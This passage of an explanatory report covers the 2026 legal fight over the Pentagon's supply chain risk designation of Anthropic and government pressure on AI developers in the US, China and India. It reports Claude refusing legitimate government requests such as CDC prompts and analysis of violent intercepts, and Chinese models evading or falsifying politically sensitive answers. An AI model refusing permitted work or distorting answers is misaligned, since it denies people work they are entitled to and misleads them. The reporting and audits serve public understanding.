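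Lin struck down the first designation in August, and the appeals court upheld the second on 25 September. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon was still removing Claude at that point. The removal was complete soon afterwards, including from Maven Smart System, a Palantir product the military uses in targeting. Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

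### Which limits were in the contract and which in the model

Both sides used the word "restrictions" for two different kinds of limit on Claude. A contractual limit is a promise by the customer, which Anthropic cannot enforce. A trained limit is part of how the model behaves, so Claude may refuse a request even if the contract allows it.

| Limit | Where it was | What happens if a user tries |
|---|---|---|
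| Lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Usage policy | The user breaches the contract, but the policy cannot stop the model |
| Making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons | Training | Claude refuses |
| General values, such as respect for privacy and political freedom | Training, through Claude's constitution | Claude may refuse, and the user may not be able to predict when |
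| Caution about classified material | Training of the commercial version | The commercial version may refuse, while Claude Gov refuses less |

Both limits that Anthropic would not give up were therefore contractual. At the hearing in May 2026, a judge asked why the company could not build the limit on autonomous warfare into the model. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that this was not currently possible because the model would need information on whether a human was involved in the decision, Courthouse News reported. Claude can receive the same request to assess a target whether an officer will review the answer or a drone will act on it.

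The boundary is less clear for surveillance. Anthropic trains Claude to respect privacy, so the model might refuse a surveillance task even if the contract permitted it. Anthropic adjusts this kind of caution for government customers. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) explains that the company created Claude Gov because a model trained to avoid harm can frustrate a military customer.

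Signing the "all lawful uses" clause would therefore have removed the two contractual limits without changing anything Claude had learned. If the Pentagon was worried that Claude might refuse an order, the clause was a poor remedy, and the department needed better testing or a differently trained model. The government came close to admitting this when its lawyers wrote that it feared hidden changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights".

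### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's answers

Hegseth mainly objected that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Voters choose the president who commands the armed forces, and Hegseth wrote that "unelected tech executives" should not take that role. Congress can ban a use of AI that it considers too dangerous, and an "all lawful uses" clause would leave the ban in force. The argument is strong even if the company's limits are sensible, because commanders may have to interpret a supplier's contract during a war. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, described this problem as "operational uncertainty" about a vendor on which a mission depends.

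Anthropic answered that it had never tried to use its policy to command a customer. It said it was declining to sell Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon could buy another model for those. Michael gave one example closer to a veto. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, and she treated the proposed exception as an offer to relax the policy. Both readings are reasonable, because an exception by phone is less restrictive than a flat ban, but a commander who needed one would still have to wait for the company's answer.

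In his memorandum, Michael also wrongly warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic's staff testified that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot reach it or see what users type, and that a new version goes into service only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it. The government produced no evidence to the contrary. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March but left it out of the next one, a week later.

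The government had stronger evidence that Claude sometimes refused official requests. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary on the appeals ruling, lists other refusals from the court record involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. Analysts who study terrorists have to read violent messages, so a model that refuses to process them fails at the task.

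Anthropic replied that the CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude, which has stricter limits than Claude Gov, and that it had worked with the agency to solve the problem. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it was unhappy with the solution. The other refusals also resemble what the commercial version does with classified material, and Anthropic had built Claude Gov to avoid such refusals. These incidents show that safety training can block legitimate government work, but they are weak evidence about the two disputed limits, because neither limit caused the refusals.

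The Pentagon's doubts grew after a military operation overseas. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), drawing on press reports that Anthropic filed in court, identifies the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a conversation with a software vendor that supports the department. Officers who depend on the model could take such a question as the first step towards withdrawing it.

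But Michael did not name the executive, and the record does not show whether the person was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Michael also did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use. The D.C. Circuit still gave the incident weight because it left the department unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

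By the summer, the Pentagon's lawyers were mainly arguing that Anthropic might secretly train new limits into a later version of Claude, and that the department's tests might miss them. Military Times quotes the appeals court's majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. The concern has some technical basis, since nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave in the future.

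Anthropic answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and can keep the old one if the new one fails its tests. It also argued that a company that meant to sabotage the military would have accepted the clause quietly instead of arguing about it for months. The second answer is persuasive about deliberate sabotage, but not about over-caution that a developer could train into a model unintentionally. That risk exists with every developer that trains its models to refuse some requests. The government conceded this when it accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it was left arguing that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

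Dunbar pointed out at the May hearing that even a department that had lost trust in Anthropic could have simply stopped buying Claude. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines". That urgency is hard to reconcile with a six-month phase-out. The government's more practical argument was that cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not remove Claude from the products that other companies build with it and sell to the military. Lin was not convinced. Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memorandum, and she noted that ordinary purchasing rules already include ways to exclude a subcontractor.

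### Was this a fight about safety work?

The dispute began over contract terms. In the negotiations that Lin describes, the Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to cancel a test, close a research project or dismiss anyone. It had given the company clearances and money in years when Amodei was publicly campaigning for AI safety, and Hegseth's January order applied to every vendor. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic was excluded because it refused to sign. On that view, a company with the same contract terms and no opinions about safety would also have been excluded.

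Several facts suggest otherwise. Much of the reason for the limit on autonomous weapons came from safety testing, and Anthropic could act on the results only through the contract, since it could not train the limit into Claude. If a buyer refuses all such terms, the safety team has no say over an unsuitable use once the company has delivered the model. Hegseth had also announced the "any lawful use" rule as a correction to "responsible AI", so he evidently saw the two subjects as connected.

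The punishment was also much broader than it needed to be for a disagreement about terms. Trump banned Claude from agencies that have nothing to do with weapons, and he and Hegseth attacked the company's beliefs. Michael listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the things that had raised the risk. Lin concluded from this that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The appeals court, which was reviewing the other designation, disagreed.

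Trump opposed Anthropic's safety policies and called the company "woke", as David Sacks had in October 2025, but the label explains little about the dispute. Neither limit concerned race, sex or party politics, and Michael's argument did not depend on Claude giving slanted answers. One judge mentioned Claude's restrictions on election denial and misinformation at the May hearing, but only as an example of a company deciding what its product may do.

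The government's case first focused on the contract and a supposed off switch, and later on the limits that Anthropic builds into Claude through safety training. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals court held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it under the second law, even if the developer means well. Every large developer trains its models this way, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

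## When does government pressure on a developer break the law?

US officials may criticise an AI developer, and an agency may decline to buy its models. Officials and agencies break the law if they use threats to suppress speech, use a contract to control what a supplier says outside that contract, or punish a company for what it has said. These limits come mainly from the First Amendment, which protects speech from governments but not from employers. A manager who cancels a bias evaluation to please the White House does not violate the First Amendment, but an official who forced the manager to cancel it might.

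In 2026 two courts considered whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech, and they reached opposite conclusions on nearly the same facts.

### Persuasion, threats and contract terms

Officials may express opinions about a company, as David Sacks did when he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, and the company can answer them. They may also informally press a private company to change what it says or carries, which lawyers call jawboning. Jawboning is lawful unless it goes beyond persuasion and becomes coercion.

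The Supreme Court ruled on informal government pressure in Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a book wholesaler lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, with a reminder that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what he had done about the lists, and he stopped selling the titles. Although the commission had no power to ban books, the Court treated the scheme as censorship.

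In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer cut ties with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would be unlawful coercion if true. Courts distinguish a threat from an argument by considering the official's tone and power over the company, how the company understood the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences. By these standards, Jim Jordan's 2025 letters to AI companies were fairly mild, since he asked for documents, not changes to a model. A regulator who asked a developer to drop a bias filter while investigating it for something else would be much closer to Vullo.

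People affected only indirectly by government pressure have a harder time suing. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's pressure on platforms to remove posts, including posts about COVID-19. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing because they could not show that officials, rather than the platforms' own rules, had caused the removal of particular posts or were likely to cause more removals. The Court did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone. A safety researcher whose managers cancelled a project after a call from a federal official would face the same difficulty, while a company that received a direct threat would find it much easier to sue.

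The government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. It may generally choose its suppliers and set its terms, as the Supreme Court held in Perkins v. Lukens Steel (1940). It may also decide what its money pays for. In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Court let the government fund family planning clinics on condition that they not offer abortion counselling within the funded programme. But in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight HIV declare their opposition to prostitution, because it also governed what the groups said outside the programme.

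The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause looks more like the condition in Rust, because it concerns what a model does for the Pentagon. The two courts in the Anthropic dispute disagreed about the Pentagon's response to Anthropic's refusal, but neither held that the Pentagon could not ask for the clause.

### The test for retaliation

Even as a buyer, the government may not punish suppliers simply for their opinions. In Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr (1996), a Kansas county had ended its contract with a rubbish haulier who often criticised its board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation, though judges must weigh that protection against the government's interests as a customer.

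A company that claims retaliation has to show three things:

1. It engaged in protected speech.
2. The government took action against it that was serious enough to matter, for instance because it would deter an ordinary person from speaking.
3. The speech caused the action.

Courts word the third part of the test, causation, differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California asked whether speech was "a substantial motivating factor" in the government's action. If it was, the government must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway, not just that it lawfully could have. When it set out the test, the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the action.

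Suppose a company refuses a contract term, and on the same day its chief executive criticizes the agency in a newspaper. The agency drops the company, which sues, claiming it was punished for the criticism. The agency will probably win if it has always dropped suppliers that refuse the term, and will probably lose if it has kept one that refused without criticizing it publicly. Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that no other vendor had ever raised its concerns, so the Anthropic case offers no such comparison.

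### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth based one of his two designations on a 2011 defence law and the other on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to designations under the 2018 Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue twice, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. Judge Rita Lin in California reviewed the designation under the defence law and the orders that Trump and Hegseth posted on social media, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the other designation.

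Lin ruled on 27 August without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the important facts. A three-judge appeals panel ruled on 25 September. Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Neomi Rao joined, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

| Question | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic engage in protected speech? | Yes | Yes |
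| Was the action against it serious enough? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the speech cause the action? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, after the designation |
| Was it a supply chain risk under the law in question? | No | Yes |

Lin had more evidence of punishment to consider, such as Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and that explains part of the disagreement. But she also found the designation under the defence law retaliatory, and according to Mondaq, the two cases involved the same underlying facts and record.

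### Did the Pentagon punish a refusal or a criticism?

Katsas thought the timeline ruled out Anthropic's speech as the cause of the Pentagon's action. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it the $200 million agreement in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Dario Amodei's long essay in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only after the company rejected the "all lawful uses" term. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote, in a passage that the law professor Eugene Volokh reprinted in Reason.

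Lin interpreted the same events differently. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without causing concern, and the private negotiations over them had stayed respectful. She found no mention of distrust or a supply chain risk in the record until after newspapers had reported the dispute. The blacklisting came one day after Amodei's public statement.

Both sides make the same kind of argument, that the other's supposed cause had long existed without consequences. The last few days don't settle the matter either, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier is better evidence, and it supports Katsas. Hegseth made his threat conditional on the contract term, and Lin's summary of the meeting mentions no demand that Anthropic stop talking to the press.

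Emil Michael's memorandum supports Lin. In it, he treated hostility in the press as adding to Anthropic's risk level and complained that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the department. An official who cared only about the contract term would have had no reason to include that complaint.

The judges also disagreed about how much weight to give insults. Katsas wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful. He emphasised the part of Hegseth's post that called Anthropic's behaviour a "textbook case of how not to do business". Lin emphasised the attacks on the company's "ideology" and "virtue-signaling", and took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, since the private talks had been polite. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, had previously upheld an executive order despite hostile remarks in accompanying talking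 points. Lin considered this case different because the hostile language was in the orders themselves.

In his post, Hegseth both demanded the contract term and attacked the company's beliefs, so mixed motives are the most natural reading. Under Lin's test, the government must then prove that it would have acted anyway. Katsas saw no causal link, which is harder to accept given Michael's memorandum. But under Lin's approach, a president's angry post could endanger a purchasing decision that officials would have made without it, and officials might learn to punish critics without saying why.

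The government also said it acted because it had lost trust in Anthropic. Lin traced the distrust mainly to the company's public criticism and worried about the consequences of that reasoning. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

Katsas instead attributed the distrust to Anthropic's actions. Claude had refused some government requests, and the company had raised a question about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic was also "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", he wrote, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A customer could have these concerns regardless of what the company told reporters.

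But the argument fits the two disputed limits poorly, because both were set by contract. Hegseth had presented signing as the way to avoid the designation, yet signing would not have changed Claude's training.

### What counts as a supply chain risk?

The defence law requires the risk to come from an "adversary" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that Congress was concerned with covert acts, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not committing one. She thought the government's reading would let a defence secretary designate any supplier he found arrogant or difficult.

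Under the 2018 Act, a supply chain risk exists if "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Katsas read "manipulate" broadly, in a sense that Anthropic's rehearing petition quotes as "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, Anthropic arranges how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and a refusal denies the user a function. RedState quotes him as calling the risk a "certainty", although he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

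The best argument for his reading is that Congress wrote "adversary" and "subvert" in the defence law, but "any person" and "manipulate" seven years later. Courts normally assume that such changes have a purpose. The government's supporters also defend the result on practical grounds. Thayer argued that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. This is also the most serious criticism of Lin's ruling, because an agency that must show grounds to suspect covert sabotage may find them only after the damage is done.

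Henderson applied the rule that a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it. Under this rule, a stadium sign that bans "guns, knives and other items" covers other weapons but not food. Since "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she would limit it to subversive or deceptive acts. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had said at the hearing in May, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness". In her dissent she warned that a contractor with a lawful restriction must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She would have set the designation aside based on her reading of "otherwise manipulate" alone, so she did not decide whether it was retaliation.

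Lawyers who advise contractors have similar concerns. National Law Review points out that a software company can cut off a customer who does not pay, which "denies" access, and that one able to send updates can "manipulate" its own product. Under the majority's reading, either of these ordinary abilities could support a designation. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind.

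The Act also requires an agency head to find that a designation is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. How much these requirements protect a company depends on how strictly judges apply them.

### Notice and less drastic measures

Michael wrote the risk assessment for the defence-law designation while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's own rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. The law also required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but the six identical letters he sent did not discuss any. Lin regarded these as serious breaches and concluded that officials had assembled the paperwork to justify a decision Hegseth had already announced.

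Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment, which requires a fair procedure before the government takes away certain rights. Damage to a company's reputation does not trigger this requirement by itself, but damage combined with the loss of a legal right can. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1971 to a Wisconsin law under which officials publicly named "excessive" drinkers and barred others from selling them alcohol. Anthropic had lost both its good name and its right to compete for federal work. She wrote that if the Pentagon had shown Anthropic its reasons first, the company could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it controlled Claude remotely.

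The 2018 Act also requires advance notice unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay. Katsas held that the Pentagon had explained itself promptly after the designation and had given Anthropic a fair chance to respond. The majority considered the lack of advance notice harmless because notice would not have changed the decision. Later events offer some support for this view, since the government dropped its claim about remote control but still defended the designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court found the company's role in training and possible updates sufficient. But excusing a lack of notice on this ground gives companies the least protection when officials have already made up their minds.

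Katsas was equally lenient about whether the Pentagon should have used milder measures. He accepted that it could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time. He reasoned that an ordinary termination on security grounds would have carried the same stigma, and that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. Lin gave little weight to similar evidence of growth because her temporary order had protected the company for most of that period.

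Anthropic won only part of its California case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action or had not taken part. She also left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the Act's notice requirements, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on fair procedure, and that the majority ignored "straightforward evidence"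 of retaliation.

One of those earlier decisions may be Hesai, which the same court issued five weeks before the ruling against Anthropic. In that case, the court held that the Pentagon should have given a company notice and a chance to reply before listing it as a "Chinese military company". Lin relied heavily on Hesai. The government will be in an awkward position if a company accused of links to the Chinese military had a stronger right to advance notice than an American supplier with a Top Secret clearance.

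Anthropic has had most of the outside support. Fifteen briefs backed it before the panel's decision, including some from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The D.C. Circuit docket also lists Dean Ball, the former White House adviser. The only outside brief supporting the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

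The same division continued in the autumn. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former security officials and the theologians supported a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The America First Policy Institute opposed one, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government told the court that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the number of contractors whose products have features the majority's reading would cover.

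By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings favouring the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent also makes a rehearing more likely. If the full court agreed with her about the word "manipulate", it could strike down the designation without addressing retaliation.

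Lin's permanent injunction remained in force after the September ruling, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* recorded no further action in that case at the time. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment, so an appeal may have followed. It had already appealed her temporary March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit upholds Lin's findings on retaliation and the D.C. Circuit keeps its own, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take the dispute.

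### Would the "unbiased AI" order survive a challenge?

Executive Order 14319 allows agencies to buy only language models that meet the truth-seeking and neutrality principles. This raises a different constitutional problem, viewpoint discrimination, in which a government favours one opinion on a subject over another. Courts almost never allow it in a law that regulates private speech. Anthropic also argued viewpoint discrimination in California, but Lin did not need to decide the issue.

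A challenger would begin with the order's one-sided list of suspect ideas. The list includes systemic racism, so a vendor whose model treats systemic racism as real is at greater risk than one whose model denies it. A federal law imposing that rule on every chatbot sold in the United States would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

The government would reply that it is only specifying the product it wants to buy. An army school may choose a history textbook that doesn't give every historian equal space, and a pensions agency may decide how its chatbot answers the public. Those answers are arguably the agency's own speech. The vendor can still sell a different model to everyone else, just as the clinics in Rust could offer abortion counselling outside the funded programme. Russell Vought's memo to agencies also helps the government, because it requires neutrality without naming any ideology.

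The outcome may depend on whether a developer can comply by giving the government a separate version of its model. Anthropic already makes one for national security customers, and writing a new system prompt takes little work. If an agency accepts a separate version, the order resembles the condition in Rust. If an agency rejects a company because of the values it trains into its commercial model, the order starts to resemble the HIV case, because the government would be using a contract to change what the company tells its other customers.

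A developer would also have to show that the order restricts its speech. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange posts under their own content rules. Writing a constitution for a model and training the model to follow it looks similar. But in May 2025, early in a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as speech. The argument would also be awkward for a company to make, because it would have to say that its model's answers express the company's views, which is close to what the order accuses developers of.

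The order's vagueness is a weaker ground for a challenge than it seems. In National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law that told a federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. The Court accepted vaguer criteria for funding than it would have accepted in a criminal law, but said the case would be different if the agency penalised disfavoured viewpoints.

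A challenge to the whole order would therefore probably fail, because agencies can lawfully apply most of it by asking for documents and buying accurate chatbots. A vendor would have a much better case if an agency cancelled its contract over a progressive answer but kept a competitor whose model was equally slanted to the right. The vendor could also claim retaliation if officials cited neutrality against it after its chief executive criticised them. The two Anthropic rulings would then matter a great deal, because Lin would treat the officials' public insults as evidence of motive, while Katsas would mostly disregard them.

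No developer appears to have sued over the order. The simplest explanation is that complying takes little work, since it mostly means handing over documents that large developers already publish. A company that has not lost a contract would struggle to show an injury, and one that has lost a bid may never learn that a bias evaluation was the reason. Users who dislike a model's new caution would have to prove that the order, and not the company's own choice, had changed the model's answers, which is the same problem that defeated the plaintiffs in Murthy.

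A lawsuit also carries commercial risks. The company would be suing a major customer for the right to sell it a model with political judgments built in, which would probably be bad publicity. It would also know that Anthropic persuaded one court that the government had broken the law and still lost its business with the Pentagon.

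## How do other governments press developers?

Anthropic could sue the US government and win part of its case. A Chinese developer is in a much weaker position because it needs government approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public. Other governments have used milder or narrower means. India issued an advisory after a chatbot offended the governing party, Britain removed bias from its testing institute's agenda, and Turkey and the European Union both acted against Grok, for very different reasons.

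### China's test before release

China makes internet companies censor their own platforms, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can fine them or shut them down. China extended this system to AI in 2023. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", a Communist Party list of twelve values including patriotism and friendship. The article bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with pornography and false information. It also tells developers to prevent discrimination by race, sex, age and other traits. The rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a laboratory may build an unfiltered model for research.

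A developer cannot test directly for values that broad. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the national standard in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks to look for instead. Eight are violations of socialist values, including separatism, harm to the national image, and violence or obscenity. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover harm to individuals, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

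The developer must write its own banks of test questions, update them at least monthly, and test the model on random samples:

| Test | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions on the political and discrimination risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
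| Questions to answer | 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Refusing more questions helps a model pass one of the last two tests but can make it fail the other. If a developer programs its model to refuse anything that mentions the Communist Party, the model might refuse 290 of the 300 forbidden questions and pass that test with 97%. But it would also refuse ordinary questions about how China is governed, and 16 such refusals out of 300 are enough to fail the other test. To pass both, the model has to distinguish a question about how the legislature works from a request for a leaflet against one-party rule.

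Similar controls apply to the training text. A developer may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy", and at least 96% of the text must pass a later manual check. The developer also keeps a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates it weekly.

The standard is only recommended, and the refusal tests appear in an appendix of reference methods. But its drafters wrote it to support filing, which gives the tests their force. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) counted DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among the services that had filed by March 2025. The total had reached 1,245 by the end of October 2026, according to the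 CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on a filed model had completed a simpler local registration. Foreign companies that want Chinese customers also file. A headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple had completed filing for its AI service on tablets and laptops.

Supervision continues after launch. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translated several of the standards, nevertheless questions how closely companies follow them while rushing out new models. It also notes that some of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, worry people everywhere.

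### The safety team as the state's enforcer

Much of this work would be familiar to a safety team in San Francisco, but in China the state decides which categories of questions it covers. A team that considered a factual answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre harmless could not act on that view.

The team must also suspend service to users who repeatedly type in forbidden content, under limits that the company announces. Under the 2023 measures, a company that discovers illegal output must stop the output, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities.

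A Chinese safety team may have more power to delay a launch than an American one, because the company has a legal reason to wait if the model fails the political test. Few of the ethics staff in Western studies had a legal reason like this to support their objections. But the Chinese team uses its influence over managers on the government's behalf, so it is not independent of the state. The same staff test for group bias and political disloyalty, and both count as safety work.

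DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies may have softened the requirements, or the government may just have wanted rules that engineers could carry out, but the list of drafters doesn't show which.

### What audits of Chinese models find

The best comparison is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, generally asking each model each question in 100 separate conversations. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

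Besides the refusals, about 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, meaning that they left out or contradicted the essential facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Users who get an answer like this may not realize that something is missing, as they would after a refusal.

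Pan and Xu tested explanations for the gap other than regulation. If Chinese training text were the whole cause, the models should do much better in English, but the language of the question mattered less than the developer's country. If the Chinese models were simply weaker, they should do badly on all topics, but the gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model from before the 2023 measures took effect. That fits the theory that the rules caused the refusals, though ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove causation. Regulation is still the most likely main cause, since the rules order companies to restrict this content.

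Newer models show the same pattern. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with information operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion). It also measures how often they comply with requests involving harmless political claims and requests involving claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests and 18% of the critical ones. From the harmless to the critical requests, compliance fell by 64 percentage points for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but by less than 10 points for ten of the nineteen models. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical requests (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%).

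A high refusal rate can therefore mean that a model declines to write propaganda or that it avoids everything embarrassing to Beijing. On a test that rewards models for refusing to write propaganda, either model would look safe.

The censorship also happens both in filters outside the model and in the model itself. Moonshot used an outside filter to block 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek's R1 model on 646 sensitive topics, recorded a similar block that showed the user the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy avoids that kind of filter, but not the censorship the model has learned. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which R1's evasions persisted across languages and passed to other models trained on its answers.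 A foreign company that builds a product on such a model may import the evasions without noticing.

### India's advisory of 2024

In February 2024 an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The chatbot replied that some experts had described Modi's policies as fascist, and it was more guarded when asked about other leaders. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, wrote on X that the answer violated India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics.

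On 1 March, weeks before a general election, Chandrasekhar's ministry sent large platforms an advisory requiring them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. They also had to ensure that their models did not permit bias or threaten the electoral process, and to report back within 15 days. The ministry did not say whether bias meant group bias or political slant. Every language model is unreliable to some extent, so on a literal reading the permission rule covered all of them.

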